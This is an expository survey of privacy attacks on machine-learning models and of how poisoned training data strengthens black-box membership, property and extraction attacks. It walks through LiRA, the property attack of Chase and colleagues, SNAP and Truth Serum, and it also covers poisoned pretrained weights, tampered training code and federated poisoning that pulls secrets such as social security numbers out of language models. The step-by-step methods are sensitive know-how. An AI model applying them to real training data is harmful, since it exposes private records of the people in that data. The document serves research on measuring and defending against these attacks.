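# Data poisoning to strengthen black-box inference attacks on machine learning models

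## Inference attacks and data poisoning before they were combined

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm sets the parameters so that the function fits a set of examples, the training set, which often contains records about people, such as hospital stays, purchases or emails. In an *inference attack*, someone uses the trained model to learn something private about those records. In *data poisoning*, someone adds chosen records to the training set to change how the trained model behaves. For years researchers treated the two as separate problems. From 2021 onwards, several groups combined them. In the combined attack, an attacker who never sees the parameters adds records to the training set, waits for the owner to train the model, and then queries it to learn more about other people's data than the same queries would reveal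 without the poisoning.

### What a trained model can reveal

Many of these attacks target classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the probability it gives to the correct class is its confidence. Training lowers the *loss*, the negative logarithm of that confidence, on the training records. Confidence therefore tends to be higher on those records than on similar new ones, and the gap is widest when the model overfits, meaning it learns details of the training records that don't hold for other data.

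*Membership inference* exploits this gap to decide whether a particular record was in the training set. For example, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explained in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that anyone who can show that a patient's clinical record helped train a model for dosing a disease's medicine has learned that she has the disease. They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail records, and guessed membership with a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for random guessing. They wanted to measure the extra risk a person takes on by letting their own record into the training set. They noted that a model that captures a real link between visible traits and a genetic disease also lets anyone make guesses about people who never contributed data, and that no useful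 model can prevent this.

How much harm revealing membership does by itself is open to dispute. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, points out that the patient example works only if everybody in the training set shares the sensitive condition. If the training set is only a sample of the population, a person can also plausibly claim that the matching record belongs to somebody else of the same age, job and postcode. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, concede that revealing membership alone is seldom a serious breach, and treat it as a proxy for more serious leaks.

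*Attribute inference* recovers an unknown field of a partly known training record. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who knows most of a colleague's answers to a survey and wants to learn the answer to a sensitive question. The attacker submits the record to the model once with each possible answer filled in, then picks the answer that gives the highest confidence in the known label.

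The weakness of this method is that an attacker may guess just as well without the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked attackers to name the 100 patients in a set of Texas hospital records who were most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 records from the same population and no model, 62% of the guesses were right, compared with 60% for a black-box attack on the model. With only 50 such records, access to the model raised accuracy from 24% to 33%, mostly because it revealed statistics about the population.

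*Property inference* tries to infer a statistic of the whole training set. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of the share of women among the faces used to train a smile detector. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) trained many classifiers on data with and without some property, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. It could identify the accents of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data. They were concerned about trade secrets. Domingo-Ferrer doubts that the technique threatens personal privacy much, since a share reveals little about any one person, except when a model is trained on one phone and every record concerns the phone's owner.

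*Data extraction* recovers actual content from the training set. For example, an email program might complete "my social security number is" with a stranger's number. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) reproduced this effect by adding one such sentence to five megabytes of financial news and training a small text model on it. When they entered the sentence up to the first few digits, the model completed the number, even though it had too few parameters to memorize the news and they had stopped training before it overfitted in the usual sense.

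### What the attacker can see

An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's parameters, as does anyone who downloads an open model. An attacker with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of an online service. Those outputs may include confidence scores, but under *label-only access* the attacker sees only the predicted class. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that tells applicants only whether they got the loan.

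Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible membership attack depends only on the loss, which an attacker can work out from a confidence score, so access to the parameters would not help. Their proof assumes that the probability of training producing any given parameters depends only on the training loss. Suri and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the parameters in small steps using a few records at a time. The optimal attack on models trained this way does need the parameters, and a white-box attack they derived from the theory outperformed its rivals, though in simple settings. In practice, attacking without the parameters still seems to be only a small disadvantage. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack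 Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones.

Losing the confidence scores is a bigger handicap. The crudest label-only attack guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly, and its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}),$$

or 55% for a model that is right on all its training records and on 90% of new ones. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, extracted more by disturbing the input and finding how far they had to move it before the label changed. In a linear model that distance carries the same information as the confidence score, and they bet that something similar would hold in deep networks. On average accuracy it did: their attack matched those that read the scores, at the price of up to thousands of queries.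 Merely hiding the scores is therefore a poor defence.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership test using confidence scores declares a record a member if its loss falls below some threshold. But records differ in difficulty. A clear photograph of a ship may get a low loss from a model that never trained on it, and an odd one may get a fairly high loss even from a model that did. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by comparing how models treat the same record when they have trained on it and when they have not. Its likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses *shadow models*, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how the victim's model would behave, a technique from Shokri and colleagues. LiRA tests a *target*, the record the attacker wants to learn about, as follows.

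1. The attacker trains many shadow models (256 in most of the experiments), half on data that includes the target and half on data that does not.
2. The attacker queries each one with the target's input, reads off the confidence $p$ in the correct class, and rescales it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and the logarithmic loss does not follow a bell curve either; the rescaled scores roughly do.
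3. To the scores from models trained with the target the attacker fits one Gaussian, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and to the scores from the others a second, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
4. The attacker queries the victim's model, rescales its confidence to a score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

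$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

If $\Lambda$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the target a member.

In an invented example, shadow models trained with the target score around 4 (98% confidence) and those trained without it score around 2 (88%), both with a standard deviation of 1. If the victim's model scores 4.5, the curve for models trained with the target is about 20 times as high as the other at that point, which is good evidence of membership. A score of 3 would not be evidence either way, because the curves cross there.

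LiRA is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that the ratio of two likelihoods gives the best test at any fixed false-alarm rate. LiRA only approximates this test because it uses a single score in place of the whole model. The attack requires a manageable amount of computation for small models. An image classifier of the kind attacked took six minutes to train, and the same shadow models can be used for every target if each record appears in half of the training sets. An "offline" version needs less computation because it trains only models without the target, then measures how unlikely the victim's score would be for a non-member. It finds at most a fifth fewer members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The success of both versions depends on the distance between the two curves, which an attacker who can only query the model cannot increase.

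### Measuring success

Earlier work mostly reported average accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure using two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first exposes anyone. The loss threshold shows the same problem in practice. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, it reached about 60% accuracy, but it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the strongest evidence of membership.

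They therefore report the *true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate*, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly labels only a set share of non-members as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members, while the earlier attacks they re-ran found between 0% and 2.2%. Label-only attacks also score poorly on this measure. Chaudhari and colleagues report that an existing one found 1.1% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 16.2% for LiRA.

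The false-positive rate has to be low because members are usually rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million candidates are members. At the CIFAR-10 rates, LiRA would correctly identify 840 of them and wrongly flag 990 non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez stress this problem and also doubt the true-positive rates themselves. In their re-test on CIFAR-10, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate when they trained the model much as in the original experiments. Strengthening the usual measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and starting from a model already trained on a larger image collection cut it to 0.5%, while accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Much of the leakage measured in 2021 therefore came from training practices that a competent developer would want to change anyway.

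Language models only partly fit that reassuring pattern. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) attacked a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a limited collection of text). They trained no shadow models and instead compared the fine-tuned model's word probabilities with those of the public original. They identified 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 14.0% at 0.1%. They note that membership attacks often fail against large models trained only on web-scale text.

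Extraction needs a different yardstick, because the attacker is choosing among many candidates. Carlini, Liu and colleagues rank every possible value of a secret by the probability the model gives it, with the likeliest at rank 1, and define

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret}).$$

A six-digit number has a million candidates, or 19.9 bits. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits and the attacker's first guess is right. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000, roughly the average for a number the model never trained on, it is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. A model may not generate a secret even when its exposure is high. In one experiment, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates, although the model gave a different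 opening digit the highest probability. Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), for instance, uses it and cautions that values depend on the set of candidates.

### What poisoning was for

Research on poisoning initially focused on the reliability of models. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) sorts the attacks by three aims. *Indiscriminate* poisoning lowers overall accuracy, for example by adding mislabelled records that shift the boundary between two classes until the model is useless. *Targeted* poisoning causes an error on one chosen input without affecting others. A *backdoor* makes the model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, so the attacker must be able to alter both the training data and later inputs. These attacks could use large amounts of poisoned data. The survey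 *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) counts anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount.

Tramèr and colleagues observed that privacy was not among these aims. Attackers had corrupted training to steal data, but they needed far more power than the ability to contribute records. Some controlled the training code and hid records inside the model. Others took part in federated learning, where many parties train one model together, and repeatedly sent manipulated updates. Auditors had also planted poisoned records to test privacy guarantees, but they measured what the model leaked about the planted records themselves. The division between poisoning and privacy attacks has lasted. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still introduces poisoning as a way to reduce accuracy, cause chosen errors or create backdoors.

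### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. In its basic form, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit. The usual way to train neural networks under this limit is *DP-SGD*, which caps the size of each record's gradient (its contribution to the parameter update) and adds random noise before every update.

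Differential privacy reduces accuracy, by ten percentage points or more according to Domingo-Ferrer when epsilon is small enough to give meaningful protection. But its limit on the influence of any one record holds for every training set, including a poisoned one. It does little against property inference, because a property such as the share of women in a large training set hardly depends on any one record. Ateniese and colleagues showed in 2013 that their property inference attack succeeded against it.

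## The threat model: what the attacker can add, know and ask

The idea behind the combined attacks came from cryptography, where being able to alter a message can help an attacker read it. Tramèr and colleagues give the *padding oracle* as one example. A server decrypts each message it receives and returns an error if the filler bytes at the end are malformed. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a message changes one byte of the encrypted text, sends it to the server and notes whether an error comes back. By repeating this at most a few hundred times per byte, the eavesdropper can work out the whole message.

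Their example of compression attacks is closer to poisoning. Compression shortens repeated text, so if an attacker can insert a guess at a secret into traffic that a website compresses and then encrypts, the encrypted text is slightly shorter when the guess is right. Without decrypting anything, the attacker puts their own data next to the secret and measures a side effect of processing the two together, as a poisoner does. But an attacker on encrypted traffic can try thousands of guesses and adapt each one to the last result, while a poisoner usually gets one attempt before training.

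Researchers also borrowed the *game* from cryptography as a way of stating assumptions. A game is an experiment with fixed rules in which an *adversary* tries to guess something hidden by a *challenger*, who stands for the model's owner. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) surveyed such games in *SoK* and found versions for membership inference alone that differed in small details which could substantially change the results.

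### The game for one record or one secret

In the game that Tramèr and colleagues defined, both players know the distribution $\mathbb{D}$ of the honest data, the training algorithm $\mathcal{T}$, and a set $\mathcal{U}$ of candidate targets.

1. The challenger draws an honest dataset $D$ from $\mathbb{D}$ and a target $z$ from $\mathcal{U}$, and keeps both hidden.
2. The adversary sends the challenger a set $D_{\text{adv}}$ of $N_{\text{adv}}$ records of their choice.
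3. The challenger trains a model on $D \cup D_{\text{adv}} \cup \{z\}$.
4. The adversary sends queries to the model and reads its outputs.
5. The adversary names a candidate $\hat{z}$, and wins if $\hat{z} = z$.

Without step 2 this is an ordinary inference game, so comparing an adversary's success with and without that step measures what the poison contributes.

The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ determines which attack the game describes. For membership inference, it is $\{x, \bot\}$, where $x$ is a record and $\bot$ means no record. For attribute inference, it contains every version of one partly known record, one for each value of the unknown field. For extraction, it contains every value a secret could take, such as all one million six-digit numbers. Few adversaries would guess the secret on the first try, so Tramèr and colleagues let the adversary rank the candidates, and they score the ranking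 by exposure.

Blind guessing wins half the time in the membership game and once in a million in the extraction game, so raw success rates mean little by themselves. Salem and colleagues favour a measure called *advantage*,

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{P - G}{1 - G},$$

where $P$ is the adversary's chance of winning and $G$ is the chance of winning from prior knowledge alone. An adversary who wins the membership game 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

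The adversary knows $\mathcal{U}$ before choosing the poison, so they can tailor it to the target. In the membership game, they have $x$ itself and don't know only whether the owner has it too. The poison has to make the model's behaviour depend more on the hidden record. Adding many correct copies of $x$ would do the opposite, because the model would then be confident about $x$ whether or not the owner's data included it.

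The measured risk also depends on how targets are chosen. Salem and colleagues point out that testing on random targets measures the average person's risk, while an adversary free to pick would choose the most exposed records. Tramèr and colleagues picked the targets in their image experiments at random, so their results do not depend on selecting easy victims.

### The game for a property of the whole dataset

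*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) defines a game for a different kind of secret, the share of training records that have a given property. In its example, small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company contributes poisoned emails to learn how negative the mood is in the others' emails, which might show that their business is going badly. The game fixes a yes-or-no property of records and two possible values for the share that have it, $t_0 < t_1$.

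1. The challenger flips a coin to get a secret bit $b$, then draws $(1-p)n$ honest records from a distribution in which a share $t_b$ of records has the property.
2. The adversary sends $pn$ poisoned records.
3. The challenger trains a model on all $n$ records.
4. The adversary queries the model, choosing each query in the light of earlier answers, and sees only predicted classes.
5. The adversary guesses $b$.

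The adversary wants to learn what share of the training records have some property, and need not know anything about any individual. The adversary only has to choose between two values named in advance, such as 5% and 10% of emails being negative. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) relaxed this restriction by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which estimated unknown shares to a precision of 0.001 with at most 12 shadow models. It also set one of the two values, $t_0$, to 0 to test whether the training set contains any record with the property, a question halfway between property and membership inference.

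Chase and colleagues noted that the same question applies to membership inference, but did not study it. Tramèr and colleagues studied it the following year.

### What both games assume

The two games share five assumptions about the adversary.

1. They add poison once, before training, and cannot add more after seeing how the model turns out. Neither game requires the poison to look plausible. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately allowed any records at all, including plainly mislabelled ones, because they wanted to know the worst case.
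2. They never see the honest data. Chase and colleagues call such an adversary *oblivious*, and note that one who can read the honest records first is provably stronger.
3. They can draw similar data. For the spam filter this seems easy, since anyone can collect cheerful and gloomy emails. The SNAP experiments were more generous, because Chaudhari and colleagues split each dataset equally between owner and attacker.
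4. They know the training algorithm. Chase and colleagues defend this for joint projects, where contributors have a right to know how their partners will process their data and most practical protocols for private joint training reveal it anyway. The defence is weaker for an outsider.
5. They can query the finished model. Neither game caps the number of queries, though Salem and colleagues show how to write a cap into the rules. A cap could matter a great deal: to rank the candidates for one six-digit secret, Tramèr and colleagues queried the model on all million values.

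Step 3 of either game does not have to involve training, because a language model can also classify records from labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *TabPATE* (2026) reports an experiment in which the attacker placed 20 mislabelled copies of a target among those examples. The average chance that the attack scored a random member above a random non-member rose from 0.73 to 0.96. On data about German borrowers, the attack found 99.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 4.7%. Adding fewer copies did not always help. On data about blood donors, at the same false-positive rate, the attack found 1.1% of members with no copies, none with ten and 15% with twenty.

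### What particular attacks add

Anyone who has similar data, knows the training algorithm and has enough computing power can train shadow models. The games don't limit the attacker's computation, but the attacks differ widely in how much they need. Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 shadow models for their main membership attack, then found that with 16 mislabelled copies per target (the target's input with a wrong label), they could do nearly as well without any shadow models.

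In the membership game, the adversary also has an exact copy of the target. Tramèr and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who had only a similar-looking image, both for making the poison and for querying. With four poisoned copies, the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. In the extraction attack, poisoning helped as long as the attacker knew more than about six English words of the text just before the secret.

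*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker on language models who knows the format of a record but not the secret in it. In the paper's worked example, the poisoned records repeat the phrase "SSN number for Alice is" followed by random digits, so the attacker also knows the victim's name and the wording around her social security number. The formal definition is harder to reconcile with an attacker who doesn't know the secret, because it draws the false numbers from the neighbourhood of the true one, which such an attacker cannot locate.

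The main attacks make the following demands, beyond similar data and knowledge of the training algorithm.

| Attack | Poisoning budget | Knowledge of the target | Models the attacker uses | Output the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property attack, Chase and colleagues, 2021 | About 10% of the training set | Two candidate shares | 50 to 1,000 shadow models, plus others to choose the queries | Predicted class, for 500 to 1,000 queries |
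| SNAP, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022 | 0.4% to tell a share of 1% from 3.5%; at most 8 records to test whether a property occurs at all | Two candidate shares; also the size of the training set | 4 shadow models per candidate share | Confidence scores; a variant needs only the class |
| Mislabelled copies, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022 | 1 to 16 copies per target | The record and its correct label | 128 shadow models, or none with enough copies | Confidence scores |
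| Chameleon, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023 | 0.6 to 3.5 copies per target on average, depending on the dataset | The record and its correct label | Up to 112 shadow models | Predicted class, for 64 queries |
| Loss Landscape Poisoning, data-only version, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026 | 100 records per secret | The record's format and the text before the secret | A stand-in model with the victim's architecture | Generated text; a variant needs the loss |

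The budgets are hard to compare because some are shares of the training set and others are counts per target. A large share can be a small number of records. The census models that Chase and colleagues attacked had training sets of only 1,000 records, so 10% meant about 100 poisoned ones. A small count per target can also add up to a large total. To save computation, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images at once, and at 16 copies each they added 4,000 mislabelled images to about 25,000 clean ones. They got similar results with 50 targets, which suggests that the attacks did not depend on reinforcing one another. Al Mamun and colleagues attacked 100 secrets at once, and in their tests on models that take both images and text, they used 10,000 poisoned records alongside about 200,000 others.

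### Different meanings of "black-box"

All five attacks are called black-box, but authors define the term differently. Chase and colleagues reserve it for attackers who see only the predicted class, and call an attack that reads confidence scores "grey-box". Salem and colleagues allow either output but call an attack grey-box if the attacker knows the model's architecture, which would make every attack in the table grey-box. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" most loosely, for an attacker who supplied the model's starting parameters and reads the finished model's raw scores. How realistic a black-box attack is therefore depends on which outputs it reads and what the attacker knows about the training.

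### Attackers who control more than data

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities. In slides on the agency's website, Vassilev lists these as query access and control over the training set, the model or the source code. Several attacks related to data poisoning require control of the code or the model, so their results are little evidence of what poisoned data alone can achieve.

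One such attacker supplies the training code. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) considers a data owner who downloads code from a public repository and runs it in a sealed environment, so that it cannot send any data out. The attacker has altered the loss function and the model's structure. While training on the owner's records, the model also memorizes synthetic inputs, and its outputs on these encode which records it trained on. The attacker later queries the synthetic inputs to learn which records were members. The attack identified more than 99% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, without shadow models, and reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Standard membership tests gave nearly the same result on tampered and clean models, because they never query the synthetic inputs.

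Unlike a contributor's records, the attacker's code handles the honest data directly, so the attack works on every training record at once. It depends on users running outside code without inspecting it. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which over 64% of participants, on average, admitted to doing this.

Another attacker supplies the starting weights. In the game Wen and colleagues define, the adversary takes a public pre-trained model, adjusts its parameters so that its loss on chosen targets is abnormal, and publishes it. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data with an algorithm they choose. The loss on targets in the victim's data then diverges from the loss on the other targets, and the adversary looks for this gap. For image models, the adversary makes the initial loss on the targets very high. This worked less well for language models, so for those the adversary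 first makes the model memorize all the targets, then relies on fine-tuning to make it forget the ones that are not in the victim's data.

For an ImageNet classifier, the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 18.8% to 50.3%. For a small language model fine-tuned on data containing planted personal details, it rose from 4.9% to 87.4%, though each planted record appeared ten times in that data, which made it easier to memorize.

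Wen and colleagues consider their assumption weaker than that of Tramèr and colleagues, since owners usually curate fine-tuning data and would probably notice mislabelled records, whereas anybody can upload a model. Which assumption is weaker depends on the owner: a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes is exposed mainly to poisoned weights, while a company that trains from scratch on data from its users is exposed mainly to poisoned records. In their survey of attacks on fine-tuning, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) still describe tampering with training data as the most common assumption. They list three other points of entry: the weights, the *adapters* (small sets of extra parameters that people share online), and commercial interfaces that fine-tune a model on data that customers upload.

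In federated learning, a dishonest participant has even more power, because participants run the training themselves and a server averages their updates each round. Al Mamun and colleagues tested one malicious participant among ten over 80 rounds. This attacker could run training in reverse on false versions of a secret, raising the model's loss on them, while the honest participant who held the real secret lowered the loss on it. Before the attack, at most 7% of the secrets had a better than even chance of being generated by the language models tested. Afterwards, 83% to 100% did, depending on the model. Someone who only contributes data cannot make the owner train in reverse, and has to find records that produce the same effect under ordinary training. Al Mamun and colleagues limited the malicious participant to black-box queries when extracting the secrets, although a participant in federated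 learning normally receives a full copy of the shared model every round.

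## 2021 to 2023: learning global properties of a training set

In 2021, Chase and colleagues described the first attack to combine poisoning with black-box inference. It aims to learn what share of the training records have some property. The attacker sees only predicted classes and must decide which of two shares, $t_0$ or $t_1$, is the true one. Later papers usually cite the attack under Mahloujifar's name, because the 2022 conference version lists the authors in reverse order.

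This research was motivated by risks to businesses. A financial company, for example, might be willing to share a model for detecting fraud but not the volume of each type of transaction it handles. The poisoned data could come from a dishonest partner in a joint project or from malware on the devices that collect the data. Cryptographic protocols for joint training do not prevent either, because they keep each partner's data secret but do not check that it is true.

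### How poison makes a share visible

The attacker collects records that have the property, labels them all 1 and contributes them to the training set. Training on these records pushes the model to associate the property with label 1. The strength of this association depends on how many honest records with the property dilute the poison, which is the number the attacker wants to learn.

Let $p$ be the share of the training set that is poison and $t$ the share of honest records with the property. For an input $x$ that has the property, the probability of label 1 in the poisoned data is

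$$w + (1-w)\,q(x), \qquad \text{with } w = \frac{p}{p+t(1-p)},$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability of label 1 in the clean data. This is a weighted average. Among training records with the property, $w$ is the proportion that are poison, which always have label 1. The rest are honest and have label 1 as often as before. The same weights apply to every such input because the attacker draws the poison from the same population as the honest records.

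Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training records are poison, so $p = 0.1$, and that an input's clean probability of label 1 is 0.38. Without poison, a good classifier would predict label 0.

- If 30% of the honest records have the property, there are 270 of them, and poison makes up 27% of all records with the property. The probability of label 1 rises to 0.55, so the prediction flips to 1.
- If 70% have it, there are 630, and poison makes up only 14%. The probability rises to 0.46, and the prediction stays at 0.

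A single predicted label therefore separates the two cases if the model has learned these probabilities well. With these numbers, this works only for inputs whose clean probability is between about 0.31 and 0.42. Below that range the model predicts 0 in both cases, and above it the model predicts 1 in both.

Chase and colleagues proved that this attack works against any training algorithm that comes close to the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which predicts the more likely label for every input and so makes as few errors as the data allow. The algorithm must come close to that optimum on both clean and poisoned data. Enough records with the property must also fall in the useful range of uncertainty, but the attacker needs fewer of them the closer the algorithm comes to the optimum. Under these conditions, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $\delta$ is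 the chance that training produces a worse model than the theorem assumes.

In the proof, the optimal classifier predicts 1 on the useful inputs if the share is $t_0$ and 0 if it is $t_1$. A nearly optimal model must agree with it on more than half of these inputs, because otherwise it would make too many errors. The attacker can therefore infer the share by taking a majority vote of the model's predictions on these inputs.

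Real models are not optimal, and an attacker does not know the clean probabilities, so the working version of the attack is rougher.

1. The attacker chooses what to poison. If the property is common, they use records without it, since a false rule is easier to teach about a small group. A spam filter will readily learn that every email with the word "security" is spam if few honest emails contain the word. For the label, the attacker picks whichever is rarer in the chosen group.
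2. To find uncertain inputs, the attacker trains many models on different samples of similar data and keeps the records that between 30% and 70% of them put in class 1. The poisoned records join the list of queries too.
3. The attacker trains shadow models on data with each of the two shares, always including the poison, and notes how they classify the queries.
4. A simple linear model learns to tell the two shares apart from those answers, which also filters out useless queries. The attacker then applies it to the answers of the victim's model.

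### Results on census records and emails

Chase and colleagues tried the attack on models that use US census records from 1994 and 1995 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and on models that detect spam in emails from the energy company Enron. The training sets were small, with 1,000 census records or 2,000 emails. Most of the models were logistic regressions, which base each prediction on one weighted sum of a record's features.

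In the emails, the attacker had to tell whether 5% or 10% were negative in tone. No column in the data recorded tone, so a separate program inferred it from the words. Chase and colleagues also added a random yes-or-no feature to both datasets, unrelated to the label or anything else. Either 30% or 70% of the emails had this feature. In every test, about 10% poison was enough for the attacker to be right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

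On the census data, they compared their attack with Ganju and colleagues' 2018 white-box attack, which trains a classifier on the parameters of shadow models.

| Property | Shares compared | White-box attack, no poison | Black-box attack, no poison | Black-box attack with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature | 5% and 15% | 52% | 50% | 100%, with 5% poison |
| Female | 40% and 60% | 96% | 61% | 99%, with 3% poison |
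| Black | 10% and 25% | 95% | 55% | 97%, with 5% poison |

The white-box attack used 1,000 shadow models, while the poisoning attack used 100. In a timed comparison on gender, the white-box attack took 1,533 seconds and the poisoning attack took 161.

For gender and race, an attacker could already infer the share from the model's parameters, so poisoning mainly made up for lacking access to them. By contrast, the random feature does not help a model trained on clean data make predictions, and the white-box attack did hardly better than guessing. Poisoning made the feature useful for prediction. An owner therefore cannot assume that a sensitive fact is safe because it is unrelated to the model's task, at least if the records contain or imply it.

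*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2021) showed that an attacker may not need to poison the data when the property does affect the task. Several parties train a model on pooled data, and one of them queries the finished model to infer how sensitive attributes are distributed in the others' data. The paper reports high accuracy on tabular, text and graph data. However, its attacker sees confidence scores, which carry more information than the labels alone, which are all that the attack by Chase and colleagues uses.

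Too much poison weakens the attack, an effect known as *over-poisoning*. The test on the tone of emails covered up to 20% poison, and accuracy started to fall within that range. For the random feature in the emails, accuracy started to fall at about 30% poison. Chase and colleagues note that a model trained only on poison contains no information about the honest data.

The formula also roughly predicts how much poison is too much. Once poisoned records outnumber the honest records with the property, most records with the property have label 1 whatever the honest labels are. An ideal classifier then predicts 1 for both candidate shares, so the attack can't tell them apart. With 10% poison in 2,000 emails, there are 200 poisoned emails and at most about 180 honest negative ones. Actual models changed less abruptly. In the census data, poison would outnumber the honest records with the random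 feature from about 13%, but Chase and colleagues saw no decline in the attack's performance up to 20%.

Because all the poisoned examples had label 1, the attack also made the models predict that label more often, which produced more true positives but also more false positives. Chase and colleagues consider the change too slight for someone who only queries the model to notice. Someone who inspected the training data could still find the poisoned examples.

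### Why better generalisation helps the attacker

Overfitting helps membership inference but weakens the property attack, which relies on the model learning how the label depends on the property across the whole poisoned population. A model that memorizes individual records follows that pattern less closely, and its predictions on uncertain inputs become erratic.

The measurements fit this explanation. The attack's accuracy rose as Chase and colleagues enlarged the training set from 100 to 1,500 records. Against neural networks trained on 1,000 census records, its accuracy fell from 100% for a network with one hidden layer to 81% for one with five. Training the five-layer network on 10,000 records raised accuracy to 92%, although that test also used more shadow models.

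So the measures against overfitting that reduced membership leakage in Jebreel and Sánchez's re-test are unlikely to help here and might make matters worse. Differential privacy also does little to hide such shares.

Some later accounts blur this difference. In *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) survey attacks in which one adversary helps another and list five works in which poisoning strengthens property inference. Their framework attributes the gains from poisoning to factors behind overfitting and memorization. This explanation fits membership inference but is hard to reconcile with the results on deeper networks. They also argue that poison makes models trained on different datasets easier to tell apart, which better describes the property attack.

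### SNAP: the same idea with confidence scores

The 2021 attack needed hundreds of shadow models for most of its tests, and poisoned data often made up a tenth of the training set. SNAP, by Chaudhari and colleagues, reduced both numbers, mainly by using confidence scores.

The attacker treats the records with the property as a subgroup and finds its most common label. They then take records with that label from the subgroup and switch them to the other label. For instance, to learn how many people in an income dataset are women who work in sales, the attacker contributes records of low-earning saleswomen labeled as high earners.

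1. The attacker trains up to four shadow models for each candidate share, on data that includes the poison.
2. They query every shadow model with many other records from the subgroup that have the common label, and rescale the confidence in the wrong label to a score $\phi$, as LiRA does.
3. For each candidate share they fit a Gaussian to the scores, then choose the threshold at which the two curves overlap least. If the curves are equally wide, this is the midpoint between their means.
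4. They query the victim's model with up to 1,000 such records. If most of the scores lie above the threshold, the attacker chooses the smaller share.

LiRA needs many shadow models because each one gives only one score per target. SNAP can use every suitable record in the subgroup, so one model gives hundreds of scores. In tests on two properties, SNAP was more than 90% accurate even with one shadow model per share.

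Chaudhari and colleagues also worked out how far the scores should move. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of the subgroup that has the common label, and let

$$r = \frac{p}{\pi\, t\,(1-p)},$$

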